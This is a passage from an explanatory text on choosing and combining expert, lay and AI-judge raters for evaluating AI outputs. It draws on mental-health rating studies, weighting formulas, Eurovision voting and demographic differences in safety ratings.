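Experts can also disagree with each other about what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 replies from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and practising. Each then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm, without knowing which model wrote it.

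The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and averaging the ratings of all three psychiatrists raised it to only 0.22 to 0.56. The most lenient psychiatrist gave an average score of 4.19 and the strictest gave 3.64.

The gap was largest, at 1.69 points, for how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this factor. In an interview, the psychiatrist explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both applied their own rule consistently, so more careful rating would not have brought their scores closer.

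The interviews also revealed broader differences among the three psychiatrists. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply might drive a person away before they sought help. The third cared most about cultural context, since advice that suits one community may be wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held different clinical philosophies, and that the average of their scores reflects a position none of them holds.

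The evidence for this is strong for one factor, acknowledging the limits of an AI. For the other factors, part of the low reliability may simply be because most replies received good scores, which left less difference in quality to detect, as with the Kanuri sentences that were all in the wrong language. The psychiatrists' scores deviated from each other by only about half a point on average. Each psychiatrist also scored each reply only once, so we can't tell how much their own scores would have varied if they had repeated the scoring.

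The strictest psychiatrist's philosophy is also harder to determine than Jafari and colleagues suggest. They describe 5 as the best score on every factor but interpret this psychiatrist's high scores for severity and likelihood of harm as greater concern. If 5 was the best score on those factors too, the psychiatrist who was strictest about stating an AI's limits was the most lenient about harm.

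The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous topics. The average deviation was about 0.60 points for replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The difference is modest, but a reliability figure for a whole test may overstate the reliability of ratings for replies about suicide.

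### How often experts agree

Psychiatry may be unusually divided, but experts in other fields do not agree very closely either. In GDPval, professionals who compared AI work with human work had an agreement rate of 71%. Patwardhan and colleagues counted a tie as half an agreement with either a win or a loss, and did not correct for chance. If both sides were equally likely to win and there were no ties, two graders choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Under those assumptions, 71% is about 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, not far above the kappa of 0.35 for the NeurIPS committees' decisions.

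Experts in GDPval agreed more often about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Experts making this comparison will therefore probably agree less as models improve, so a fall in agreement from one model to the next does not necessarily mean that the graders have become worse.

Clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's replies agreed with each other at similar rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies about serious mental health situations and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. How far this exceeds chance depends on how many replies they rated undesirable. If they rated half undesirable, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they rated only a fifth undesirable, two clinicians would agree 68% of the time by chance,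 and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

HealthBench, another OpenAI test, asks physicians whether a model's answer to a health question meets written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) attributes only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts to differences between physicians and 15.8% to differences between criteria. The other 81.8% was specific to the case, including any one-off mistakes. The HealthBench physicians therefore did not divide clearly into strict and lenient raters, as the three psychiatrists did.

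The physicians had more than twice the odds of disagreeing when a case lacked information they needed, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. A developer could therefore reduce some disagreement by adding details such as the patient's age and symptoms to the question. The physicians also agreed more about clearly good and clearly bad answers than about those in between. But missing information and answer quality each accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained.

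Written criteria may help because they settle in advance what a good answer must contain, but experts may not be able to write down everything they look for. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a small language model imitate each of nine experts who had scored business proposals. They first gave the model an expert's professional background, then added the criteria the expert reported using. With the criteria added, the model matched the expert's scores less often for seven of the nine. The experts may have left out much of what guided their scores, or misremembered it, since they wrote the criteria after scoring. The method for editing the model may also have been poor at using written rules. Still, a developer should check that experts reach the same verdicts with a rubric as without one, and investigate when they don't.

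### Is lay preference the thing to measure?

Lay raters who disagree with experts are not necessarily wrong. A chatbot is meant to serve its users, so if they find a reply comforting, an expert's complaint about its technique may not matter. For qualities such as feeling understood, the evaluation should arguably measure the user's experience.

Kumar and colleagues have some evidence for this view. In one of their datasets, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. For six qualities, the crowd's ratings agreed with theirs more closely than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. If the aim was to make those people feel supported, the crowd was the better judge of whether a reply had succeeded.

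Some of the crowd's advantage over the experts may not be real. Kumar and colleagues point out that support-seekers and crowd workers may both give high scores out of politeness, which would make them appear to agree. Differences in leniency also lower kappa, so stricter experts would get a lower figure even if they ranked the replies in the same order as the support-seekers. The crowd's agreement with the support-seekers was only 0.33, so asking support-seekers directly would be a better way to learn how they felt than relying on either group.

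The main objection to the argument is that a preference is a poor guide when the person doesn't know what they are choosing. Lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, but they often didn't notice when a reply endorsed the user's side of the story, so they couldn't factor it into their ratings.

Preferences can also change with time. Someone who gives an answer a thumbs-up right after reading it may regret following the advice a month later. The answer may also affect people who don't get to rate it, such as a user's sister when a chatbot agrees that she is to blame for a quarrel.

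None of this proves that the experts' standard is right. Chi and colleagues did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and they acknowledge that it can be appropriate, for example when someone has been treated unfairly. Their experts also agreed only moderately about when endorsement was present. Jafari and colleagues add that patients, carers and peer supporters have experience of mental health care that psychiatrists may lack.

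Developers could investigate why lay raters and experts disagree by telling the lay raters what the experts found and asking them to choose again. If 60% of raters first prefer a reply that takes the user's side, but only 30% still prefer it after someone points this out, the first result depended largely on what raters had overlooked. If the figure stays at 60%, the raters and the experts probably want different things from a chatbot, and professional training does not entitle the experts to decide for everyone. The explanation would need neutral wording, because raters may otherwise defer to the experts. For questions of harm, a developer would also need to track how users fare over a longer period.

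### Matching raters to the question

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a baby's fever. Whether the reply gives a safe temperature threshold is a medical question, and parents' finding the reply convincing is no evidence that the threshold is right. A doctor or nurse should check the threshold, preferably knowing the baby's age and symptoms.

Parents can judge better than doctors whether a worried parent would understand the reply, because doctors already know what it explains. A good test would be to ask parents what they would do next, since people can misunderstand an explanation they find clear. The best raters would be parents who had recently asked a similar question, because even crowd workers with children would have to imagine the worry.

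Doctors may also disagree about whether the chatbot should send every slightly doubtful case to a clinic. Some will care more about catching a rare serious illness, others about avoiding needless visits. If they disagree because their priorities differ, recruiting more doctors will only give a more precise average of incompatible rules. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start rating, so that a developer can report the scores for each approach separately. They also recommend closer human review when experts strongly disagree.

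The developer still has to decide which rule the chatbot will follow, and that decision can make rating much easier. The psychiatrists could not agree on how well replies acknowledged the limits of an AI, but if the developer requires every reply to say explicitly that it comes from an AI, almost any careful reader can check this. Psychiatrists could then spend their time on the risks that lay raters are likely to miss.

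## How should experts' and lay raters' scores be combined?

Experts' and lay raters' scores need to be combined only when both groups judge the same thing, such as how good an answer is overall, and the developer wants one result, which is often the case. Experts are usually less biased, but a developer can afford many more lay raters, whose random errors then largely cancel out.

### Three experts or thirty lay raters

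Suppose three experts score an answer. They have no shared bias, and each expert's random error has a typical size (standard deviation) of 1.0 point. Thirty lay raters score the same answer with a typical random error of 1.5 points each and a shared bias of 0.7. To compare the two panels, we can use the mean squared error, the average squared distance between a panel's score and the answer's real merit. For K raters with shared bias $b$ and independent random errors of size σ, it is

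$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

The three experts' mean squared error is 0 + 1/3 = 0.33. The thirty lay raters' is 0.49 + 2.25/30 = 0.57. The 0.49 is their squared bias, which adding more lay raters wouldn't reduce, so no number of them would match the three experts. If their bias were 0.4 instead of 0.7, the thirty lay raters' error would be 0.24, lower than the experts'. The two panels would be equally accurate at a bias of about 0.51.

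A mixture can do better than either. If the experts' average gets a weight of $w$, the lay average gets 1 − w, and the two groups' random errors are independent, then

$$\text{MSE} = w^2 \times 0.33 + (1-w)^2 \times 0.57.$$

The error is lowest, at 0.21, when $w$ is 0.57/(0.33 + 0.57), or about 0.63. The table shows the error for other weights and biases.

| Weight on the experts' average | Lay bias 0.4 | Lay bias 0.7 | Lay bias 1.5 |
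|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lay raters only) | 0.24 | 0.57 | 2.33 |
| 0.09 (all 33 people count equally) | 0.20 | 0.47 | 1.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 1 (experts only) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Pooling all 33 people's scores gives the experts only 9% of the weight, so at a bias of 0.7 the result is worse than using the experts' scores alone. Giving each group half the weight is nearly as good as the best mix. This is a reasonable default when the developer doesn't know the bias, but it does worse than the experts alone if the bias is above about 0.96.

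When the same people score two models, their bias affects the comparison only if it favours one model, for instance because that model flatters its users more.

### A gap between the groups does not show who is wrong

The developer has to know the bias to use the best weight. With 100 answers, they could measure the average gap between the two groups to within about 0.13 points. But a gap of 0.7 could mean that the lay raters score 0.7 too high or that the experts score 0.7 too low. If the experts were the biased group, the best weight for them would be 0.08 instead of 0.63, but the ratings would look the same. To find out which group is biased, the developer needs an outside standard, such as items with known answers or a record of what happened to people who followed the advice.

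In safety ratings, experts are sometimes stricter than lay raters and sometimes more lenient. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority verdict on the chatbot conversations in DICES with a label from the in-house experts who write the rating guidelines. The two differed on 34% of conversations, with 30% called unsafe only by the experts and 4% only by the crowd.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, found the opposite difference for AI-generated images. For their dataset, DIVE, 637 lay raters of varied backgrounds rated 1,000 images and the prompts that produced them. Raters trained in a safety policy had judged many images safe that the lay raters considered harmful, especially images with stereotypes or hateful content.

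Rastogi and colleagues chose the images in a way that exaggerates this difference. They preferred images that had divided the trained raters and, among equally divisive ones, those that most trained raters had called safe but the submitter had called unsafe. The trained raters would probably have missed a smaller share of harmful images in a random sample. Neither study has an outside standard, so neither can show which group was right.

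### Equal weights, leniency and tested raters

The simplest rule is equal weighting, but the developer has to decide whether to give equal weight to each person or to each group. The developer can also correct for differences in raters' leniency. Suppose one rater averages 80 points and another averages 60 on a set of answers they have both scored. The generous rater then gives a new answer 75, and the harsh one gives a different answer 70. The first answer has the higher raw score, but it is 5 points below its rater's average, while the second is 10 points above, so the correction reverses their order.

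A developer who has items with known answers can give more weight to raters who do well on them. For numerical scores, if the raters' errors are independent, each rater's weight should be proportional to 1/MSE. The best mix of experts and lay raters described above follows the same rule. For yes/no questions, the corresponding weight for a rater who is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A rater with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.2 and one with 70% accuracy gets 0.85, so one 90% rater outvotes two 70% raters but not three.

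The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a stricter method for experts who estimate uncertain quantities. Each expert gives a low, middle and high estimate for every question, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low estimate 5% of the time and above the high one 5% of the time. Some questions are tests whose answers the organiser already knows. An expert's calibration score is the probability that someone with accurate ranges would do at least as badly on the tests by chance. The organiser weights each expert by this score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

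On 20 test questions, an accurate expert's ranges should miss the true value about twice. An expert whose ranges miss once on each side, with the other 18 true values split evenly around the middle estimates, gets a calibration score of 1. An expert whose ranges miss five times on each side, with the other ten values split evenly, scores about 0.0001, so their opinion will hardly count. Most raters of AI outputs give a single score rather than a range, so Cooke's full method rarely applies, but a developer can still use its test questions and cutoff.

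A short test measures accuracy badly. If one rater is right 80% of the time and another 70%, the weaker rater will score higher on a ten-item test about 22% of the time. Precise weights based on such a test would mostly reflect luck. The psychologists Mannes, Soll and Larrick propose ranking the raters by past performance and taking a simple average of the top few raters' scores, for example the top five. This rule is cruder than precise weighting but less affected by luck.

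Whether it helps to average only the best raters' scores depends on whether the other raters' errors are random or come from a shared bias. Suppose five of 30 raters have random errors with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the other 25 have random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5. If nobody is biased, averaging all 30 gives a mean squared error of 0.07, and averaging only the best five gives 0.20. If the other 25 share a bias of 0.7, the error for all 30 rises to 0.41, while the error for the best five stays at 0.20. The developer should therefore leave out raters who share a bias but keep those whose errors are only random.

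The test items must include the kinds of mistakes the developer is worried about. A test made up of obvious errors would give lay raters nearly the same weight as experts, even if the lay raters missed every subtle error.

### Weights from agreement

Known answers are expensive, so many projects estimate each rater's accuracy from agreement with the other raters. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016), a survey of how researchers collect labels for images, cites work by Sheng and colleagues showing that weighting votes by estimated quality can be highly effective if the organiser also buys extra labels for selected items. The survey also describes methods for combining weak labels from a crowd with strong labels from experts.

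The classic method comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. It starts by treating the majority's label for each item as correct. It then estimates how often each rater gives each label when the correct one is, say, "good" or "bad". It uses these error rates to recalculate the probability that each item is good, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate. It repeats the last two steps until the results stop changing.

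This works well if most raters are right and their mistakes are independent. A careless rater disagrees with everyone at random and soon loses influence. But when most raters share a mistake, the method can also reduce the influence of the few who are right.

Suppose two experts and three lay raters label 100 answers, of which 60 are good, 20 are obviously bad and 20 are polished but wrong. The experts label all of them correctly. The lay raters call every polished answer good but label the other 80 correctly. The method starts from the majority's labels, under which 80 answers are good and 20 are bad. Judged against those labels, the lay raters make no mistakes, and the experts wrongly reject 20 of the 80 "good" answers, or 25%. Recalculating the labels with these error rates changes none of them, so the method stops. It estimates that the lay raters are 100% accurate and the experts 80%,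 when the true figures are the reverse.

A few answers whose quality is already known can correct this. If the developer marks ten of the polished answers as bad from the start, the method estimates that lay raters pass a third of bad answers, and after a few rounds it labels the other ten polished answers bad too.

### One score, two scores or two stages

A pooled score is suitable when experts and lay raters are trying to measure the same thing and differ mainly in how accurately they measure it. If they measure different things, the weight given to each group can determine which model wins. Suppose experts give model A 80 points for accuracy and model B 65, while lay raters give A 60 points for clarity and B 85. A wins by 72.6 to 72.4 if the experts' scores have a weight of 0.63, but B wins by 75 to 70 if both groups are weighted equally. An error formula can't determine the right weight,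 because accuracy and clarity are different goals.

In that case the developer can report two scores and set a minimum for each. A medical chatbot might need 75 for accuracy and 60 for clarity, so that a very readable answer can't make up for a dangerous one. Model A would pass and model B would fail. The two scores show what the developer would give up by choosing either model, though they don't produce a single ranking.

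Another option is to have lay raters screen all the items and send only the disputed ones to experts. This saves expert time, but experts will never see a mistake that all the lay raters make. In the example with 20 polished answers, the three lay raters agreed on every item, so the experts would have had nothing to review.

Lay raters are more useful at this stage if a single objection is enough to refer an item. Suppose each lay rater has an independent 30% chance of noticing a flaw. On a panel of five, a majority will notice it only 16% of the time, but at least one rater will notice it 83% of the time. Acting on a single objection also produces more false alarms. If each rater independently objects to 5% of sound answers, at least one of the five will object to 23% of them.

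Experts should also check a random sample of the answers that nobody disputed. Suppose lay raters pass 750 of 1,000 answers without objection, and experts check 75 of those and find six serious errors. That suggests about 60 serious errors among the 750, although the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 120. The experts would review 325 answers (the 250 disputed ones and the sample of 75) instead of 1,000, and the developer would have an estimate of how many serious errors the lay raters missed.

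Experts can also label examples first to guide lay raters. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* describes a study in which a single example labelled by an expert, such as a picture of one breed of bird, was enough for crowd workers to label further pictures reliably. This should work best where the difference between categories is easy to see once someone has pointed it out.

### Discussion after independent scoring

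Raters can also try to resolve their differences by talking. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) measured how much discussion changed raters' scores. The raters judged critiques of arguments about questions that have no answer key, in fields such as ethics and AI safety. They scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including strength and clarity.

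In one test, four raters scored all 52 critiques and two others scored some of them. They scored without seeing each other's scores, then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. Under the rules, they could change a score only because of a point about the critique itself, not merely because others disagreed.

Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between each person's scores and the group's final average, with the overall score making up half of the measure. The raters' average distances ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards.

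Much of this improvement may not have needed a discussion. Before seeing anyone else's scores, Cooper rechecked most of her own, with AI judges' verdicts at hand. Rechecking reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Her distance after the discussion must lie between 0.058 and 0.069, so rechecking accounted for roughly 70% to 85% of her total improvement. She thought the AI verdicts had helped little compared with looking again. But she had made many of her first ratings under earlier versions of the rubric, so she may have had more to correct than the others.

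Some disagreements came from simple mistakes, such as misjudging by eye what share of a critique's claims were correct, and the raters resolved these easily. Most of the large differences shrank to 0.3 or less, but three remained. In one, each side found the other's reading of the text implausible. Another depended on how convincing the raters found a thought experiment, and the third on whether the original argument had already allowed for the objection.

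Using the final average as the standard makes results look better than they should, because the same people produced that average by discussing the critiques. A second group might have settled on different scores. At NeurIPS, discussion barely brought the two committees into closer agreement.

Discussion also takes a lot of time. If only the four main raters attended both meetings, they spent a combined 30 hours or so on 52 critiques, or about 35 minutes per critique. Scoring a short critique takes one rater 5 to 15 minutes. For the rest of the dataset, Cooper and colleagues discussed only large disagreements and always kept the original scores. A developer could have every rater recheck their own scores first, then discuss only the differences that remain. All the raters in this test were experts. In a mixed group, lay raters may defer to the experts, which would remove the independent information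 in their scores.

### Seventy years of Eurovision

The Eurovision Song Contest has experimented with panels since 1956, and in recent decades has combined the votes of music professionals and the public. At the first contest, two jurors from each country voted in secret (Robertson, 2021, *How Tonight's Eurovision Voting Works?*). Since 1975, the top song in each set of votes has received 12 points, the second 10, and the next eight from 8 down to 1.

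Before 2016, each country in the Eurovision Song Contest combined its jury's vote and its public vote into one result. If the public's favourite out of 25 songs came last with the jury, its average rank would be 13, and it could easily get no points. In 2016 the contest's organiser, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), began to award the two sets of points separately. The EBU's *Eurovision Song Contest voting set for massive change* (2016) explains that the public's favourite would now get 12 points whatever the jury thought. The contest still adds the points together to find the winner, but viewers can see where the juries and the public disagree.

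From 2018, the EBU also gave more weight to the highest places in each juror's ranking when combining votes within a jury, according to Eurovisionworld's *Voting systems in Eurovision history*. This limits the damage that one hostile juror can do. If four jurors rank a song first and a fifth ranks it 25th, its average rank is 5.8, but it keeps about four fifths of the maximum score when most of the weight is on the top places. Judged sports use trimmed means for a similar purpose.

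Eurovision's juries and the public have often wanted different winners. The Eurovision site ESC Insight (2026) reports that the winners from 2023 to 2025 all won the jury vote comfortably but finished more than 100 points behind the leader in the public vote. In 2025, Israel's song won the public vote but came second overall (Ghermezian, 2025, *Eurovision Song Contest Changes Public Voting Rules After Israel Scandal*).

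At Eurovision, juries and the public have nearly equal numbers of points to give. With 35 countries, as in 2026, the juries award 35 sets of points and the public awards 36, because viewers in the rest of the world count as one more country. Even so, the group whose points separate the songs more widely has more influence on the result. If one song leads another by 200 points with the juries and trails by 120 with the public, the juries' favourite finishes ahead.

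When a developer averages expert and lay scores, the group whose scores vary more between models can also have more influence on the result. Suppose the standard deviation of average scores across models is 10 points for experts and 4 for lay raters, and the two groups' averages are uncorrelated. If both groups get equal weight, the experts account for 100/(100 + 16), or 86%, of the variance in the combined score. Rescaling the scores to the same spread before averaging gives the groups equal influence, but it can magnify noise if the lay raters' averages are close together because the models are equally good.

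### How interested parties influenced both groups

In 2022 the EBU removed six juries' votes from a Eurovision semi-final after it found signs of vote swapping. ESCXTRA's *EBU reveals Eurovision 2022 irregular voting patterns* (2022) reports that four of the six juries each put the other five countries in their top five. The other 15 juries ranked five of those six countries outside their top eight, according to OnEurope's *EBU says more on rigged voting at 2022 Eurovision*.

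The swapping stood out because most juries took no part in it. If 11 of the 21 juries had joined, the honest ones would have looked unusual, and a method like Dawid and Skene's would have given them less weight. The public vote could then have served as a second check.

ESCXTRA's *EBU updates voting rules ahead of Eurovision 2026* (2025) reports that after 2022 the EBU let only the public vote in the semi-finals. That removed the risk from juries but left no second group to balance a campaign aimed at voters. After the 2025 contest, Slovenia's broadcaster asked for an audit of the public vote and Finland's asked for a review. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the EBU's members adopted tougher rules in response to allegations that Israel had manipulated the vote.

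The 2026 changes to Eurovision voting limit individual votes, guard against outside promotion, improve detection of coordinated or fraudulent votes, and return juries to the semi-finals (EBU, 2025). Daily Sabah's *EBU reshapes Eurovision voting to restore audience trust* reports that the limit fell from 20 votes per payment method to 10, and that juries grew from five members to seven, at least two of them aged 18 to 25. It also says that juries were opened to people such as music journalists and teachers, and that jurors had to sign a declaration that they would vote independently.

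Eurovoix's *Eurovision 2026* (2026) reports that four countries had six jurors instead of seven in the final because of absences. If jurors are independent, losing one raises the random error of the average by only about 8%.

The limit on votes matters much more. Suppose 5% of voters use all their votes on one song, while everyone else votes once for something else. With a limit of 20 votes each, that 5% cast 51% of all votes. With a limit of 10, they still cast 34%. Someone with two payment methods can vote twice as often.

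The EBU is considering a stricter voting rule. Aussievision's *Eurovision could introduce major changes to public voting by 2028* (2026), citing a proposal that the Euro Trip podcast has seen, reports that each person would vote once online, ranking three songs to receive 12, 10 and 8 points. Broadcasters have until 8 January 2027 to respond. The rule would stop enthusiasts from voting repeatedly, but people would still decide for themselves whether to vote, so those who care strongly about a song or a country would be more likely to take part.

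### Who the lay raters are

A developer's choice of lay raters sometimes changes the verdict. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed the DICES ratings by raters' backgrounds. In one conversation, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully went along with it. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of the Black raters and 36% of the White raters. At these rates, 43% of a panel with 80% White and 20% Black raters would be expected to call it unsafe, so the majority verdict would be safe. With equal numbers of each, 53% would call it unsafe.

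The figures come from only 23 Black and 25 White raters, and Homan and colleagues chose the conversation to illustrate the problem. Across the larger dataset of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, they found no clear difference between most racial or ethnic groups once they held other characteristics constant. Combinations of characteristics mattered more. South Asian women, for instance, were more likely than White raters to object to a conversation, and East Asian women were less likely.

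The DIVE study of images also found small average differences. When a woman and a man rated the same image for harm to themselves, the probability that the woman gave the higher score was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White rater, and 0.503 for a rater from the youngest generation compared with one from the oldest.

Small average differences can still change the verdict on particular items. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters from one group and compared them with panels drawn from everyone else. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 images in the bias category (about 6%) that the other panels would probably have passed. A developer who wants to find every offensive image will notice this difference, though one who only wants to compare two models' average safety may not.

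Raters' backgrounds don't always affect their answers. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better of two actions in everyday scenarios. The share who chose the action that showed a given trait was similar in all demographic groups, but groups with the same overall share can still disagree about individual scenarios.

### Choosing the jury openly

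Every panel has some demographic make-up, even if nobody chose it. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose that developers choose it explicitly. They trained a model on many people's toxicity labels for comments to predict how each person would label a new comment. The developer decides how many seats on a jury go to each group. The software repeatedly draws people from the dataset to fill those seats, predicts their votes and combines the results into a verdict.

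Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries that would judge whether comments were toxic. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members that the dataset would have produced by default. This changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The new verdicts reflect the moderators' views about who should decide, so they aren't necessarily better.

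The votes are also predicted by a model rather than collected from the jurors. Its predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one label for everyone. A developer who relies on predicted votes from a small group should still check them against new ratings from members of that group.

The software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. A developer with real ratings can do something similar by hand. For the lynching conversation, the expected share of "unsafe" votes is 47% with a jury of eight White and four Black members, and 53% with a jury of six and six. When changing two or three seats would reverse the verdict, the developer should report the split as well as the verdict.

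Reweighting existing ratings is cheaper than recruiting a new panel, but makes the result less precise. Suppose a developer wants to give half the votes to a group that makes up ten of 100 raters. Each of the ten then counts nine times as much as each of the other 90, and the panel's average is only about as precise as that of 36 equally weighted raters. Recruiting 40 more people from the group would be a better use of money than collecting more ratings from everyone.

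## Can AI judges fill places on the panel?

An AI judge can score thousands of answers for less than the cost of another human rater. How much it improves a panel depends on how closely its scores follow those of the human raters and how often several AI judges make the same mistake.

### One more linguist or one more model

In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had three professional linguists and three small AI judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each score the same 300 translations. For each one, a model translated an English sentence into another language and back, and the raters scored from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning had survived. The raters compared two English texts, so they didn't need to know the other language.

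| Pair of raters | Range of correlations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 0.79 to 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Two linguists | 0.69 to 0.72 | 0.70 |
| An AI judge and a linguist | 0.59 to 0.70 | 0.65 |

The average of the three AI judges correlated with the average of the three linguists at 0.78. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a second panel of three linguists would correlate with the first at about 0.88, so the AI panel is a weaker substitute for people than Burkert and colleagues suggest. They treat it as a reliable stand-in because 0.78 is at least as high as the correlation between two linguists, but single raters normally correlate less than panel averages do.

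The same correlations give a rough idea of what an AI judge adds. Suppose a developer wants to know what a very large panel of linguists would say, and can afford three linguists plus a few extra raters. If every rater's scores have the same spread and count equally, the small panel's average should correlate with the large panel's as follows:

| Raters added to the three linguists | If they are linguists | If they are AI judges |
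|---|---|---|
| None | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| One | 0.951 | 0.946 |
| Two | 0.960 | 0.942 |
| Three | 0.967 | 0.935 |

Adding one AI judge to a panel of three linguists helps nearly two thirds as much as adding a fourth linguist. Adding a second AI judge makes the panel slightly worse, and adding a third cancels the gain. The AI judges resemble each other more than they resemble the linguists, so each new one gives more weight to whatever the AI judges have in common. Counting the average of all three AI judges as a single rater instead gives a correlation of 0.950, almost the same as with a fourth linguist. The differences are small because three linguists are already a reliable panel for this task.

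### When AI judges agree

The AI judges may correlate less with the linguists only because linguists make more random errors. We can correct for this by dividing the average correlation between the groups by the square root of the product of the averages within them:

$$\frac{0.653}{\sqrt{0.827 \times 0.703}} \approx 0.86.$$

If the two groups applied the same standard and differed only in random error, the result would be 1. It was 0.86, so about a quarter of the variation that the AI judges share is missing from what the linguists share. That quarter could be an error common to the AI judges, or it could reflect something real in the translations that the linguists miss. The sample also makes the AI judges look slightly more alike than they are, because Burkert and colleagues chose equal numbers of translations with low, middling and high AI scores. On the full set, the AI judges' scores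 correlated with one another at 0.80.

Shared errors are easier to see on items with a reference answer. In Kohli's main test, the nine AI judges that were worth about two independent votes gave a unanimous verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, because errors correlated at 0.39 between models from different companies, compared with 0.44 for models from the same one. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

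Newer models are more accurate but no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* estimates that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were together worth 1.4 independent judges, while ten judges built from five small open models were worth 3.5. Yet a majority vote of the three leading models chose the better answer 93.3% of the time. Adding other models to make a panel of 11 raised its worth to 3.8 independent judges but lowered the majority's accuracy to 91.5%. This effective number of judges measures how much a panel gains from its size, and a few excellent judges can beat a larger, more varied group. After the first good AI judge, though, money is probably better spent on people than on more AI judges.

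Treating AI votes as independent also makes results look too certain. When ten AI judges compare 100 pairs of answers, they produce 1,000 votes on only 100 pairs. In one set of simulated panels this size, 28% showed a significant difference when each vote counted as a separate observation but not when each pair did.

### Whose standard the panel applies

An AI judge's ratings may also be closer to those of one group of people than another. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used summaries scored by three experts and five crowd workers. They converted the scores into choices between two summaries, with ties allowed, and had GPT-4o mini make the same choices. They then hid one person's choices at a time and predicted them from the remaining ratings.

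| Ratings used for the prediction | Experts' choices predicted | Crowd workers' choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Other people only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| AI judge only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| Both | 65.3% | 42.3% |

With one expert hidden, five of the seven remaining people were crowd workers, so the human ratings mostly reflected the crowd workers' taste. The AI judge's choices were closer to the experts', so adding the judge moved the combined verdict toward the experts' views. This made the experts' choices easier to predict and the crowd workers' much harder.

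Adding the AI judge therefore changed whose standard the panel applied. Suppose a developer recruits ordinary users to find out which of two chatbots they prefer, then adds several AI judges to make the result more reliable. That may well make the result more repeatable, but it could also move it closer to what an expert would prefer. Zhang and colleagues tested only eight people and one small, older model here, so the size of the shift will vary, and other AI judges may lean towards a different group.

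Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations about personal problems. The median weighted kappa between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts was 0.60, slightly higher than between two experts and nearly twice as high as between the crowd and the experts. Gemini did not necessarily outperform the experts, because its scores were compared with the median of three experts, which is less noisy than one expert's score. Its lead over the crowd is more convincing, although its prompt included worked examples and most of the crowd workers had no training.

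Gemini tended to agree with the experts on the qualities they agreed on themselves, and did worse where they were divided. This suggests that an AI judge can apply a standard experts share but can't provide one when they disagree.

Some disagreement between people and AI judges comes from differences in their instructions. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had Claude Sonnet 5 and native speakers of 11 languages review models' solutions to maths problems. Claude and the speakers agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was right (a kappa of 0.93), but hardly at all on whether a model had noticed a key detail and then dropped it (0.09). Claude's instructions defined this mistake more broadly than the people's did. When Beesetty gave Claude the people's exact instructions, its kappa with a second group of native speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64, close to the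 0.66 between the two groups of people. Developers should try giving a model the same instructions as people before they conclude that it can't do the job.

### A preference for their own work

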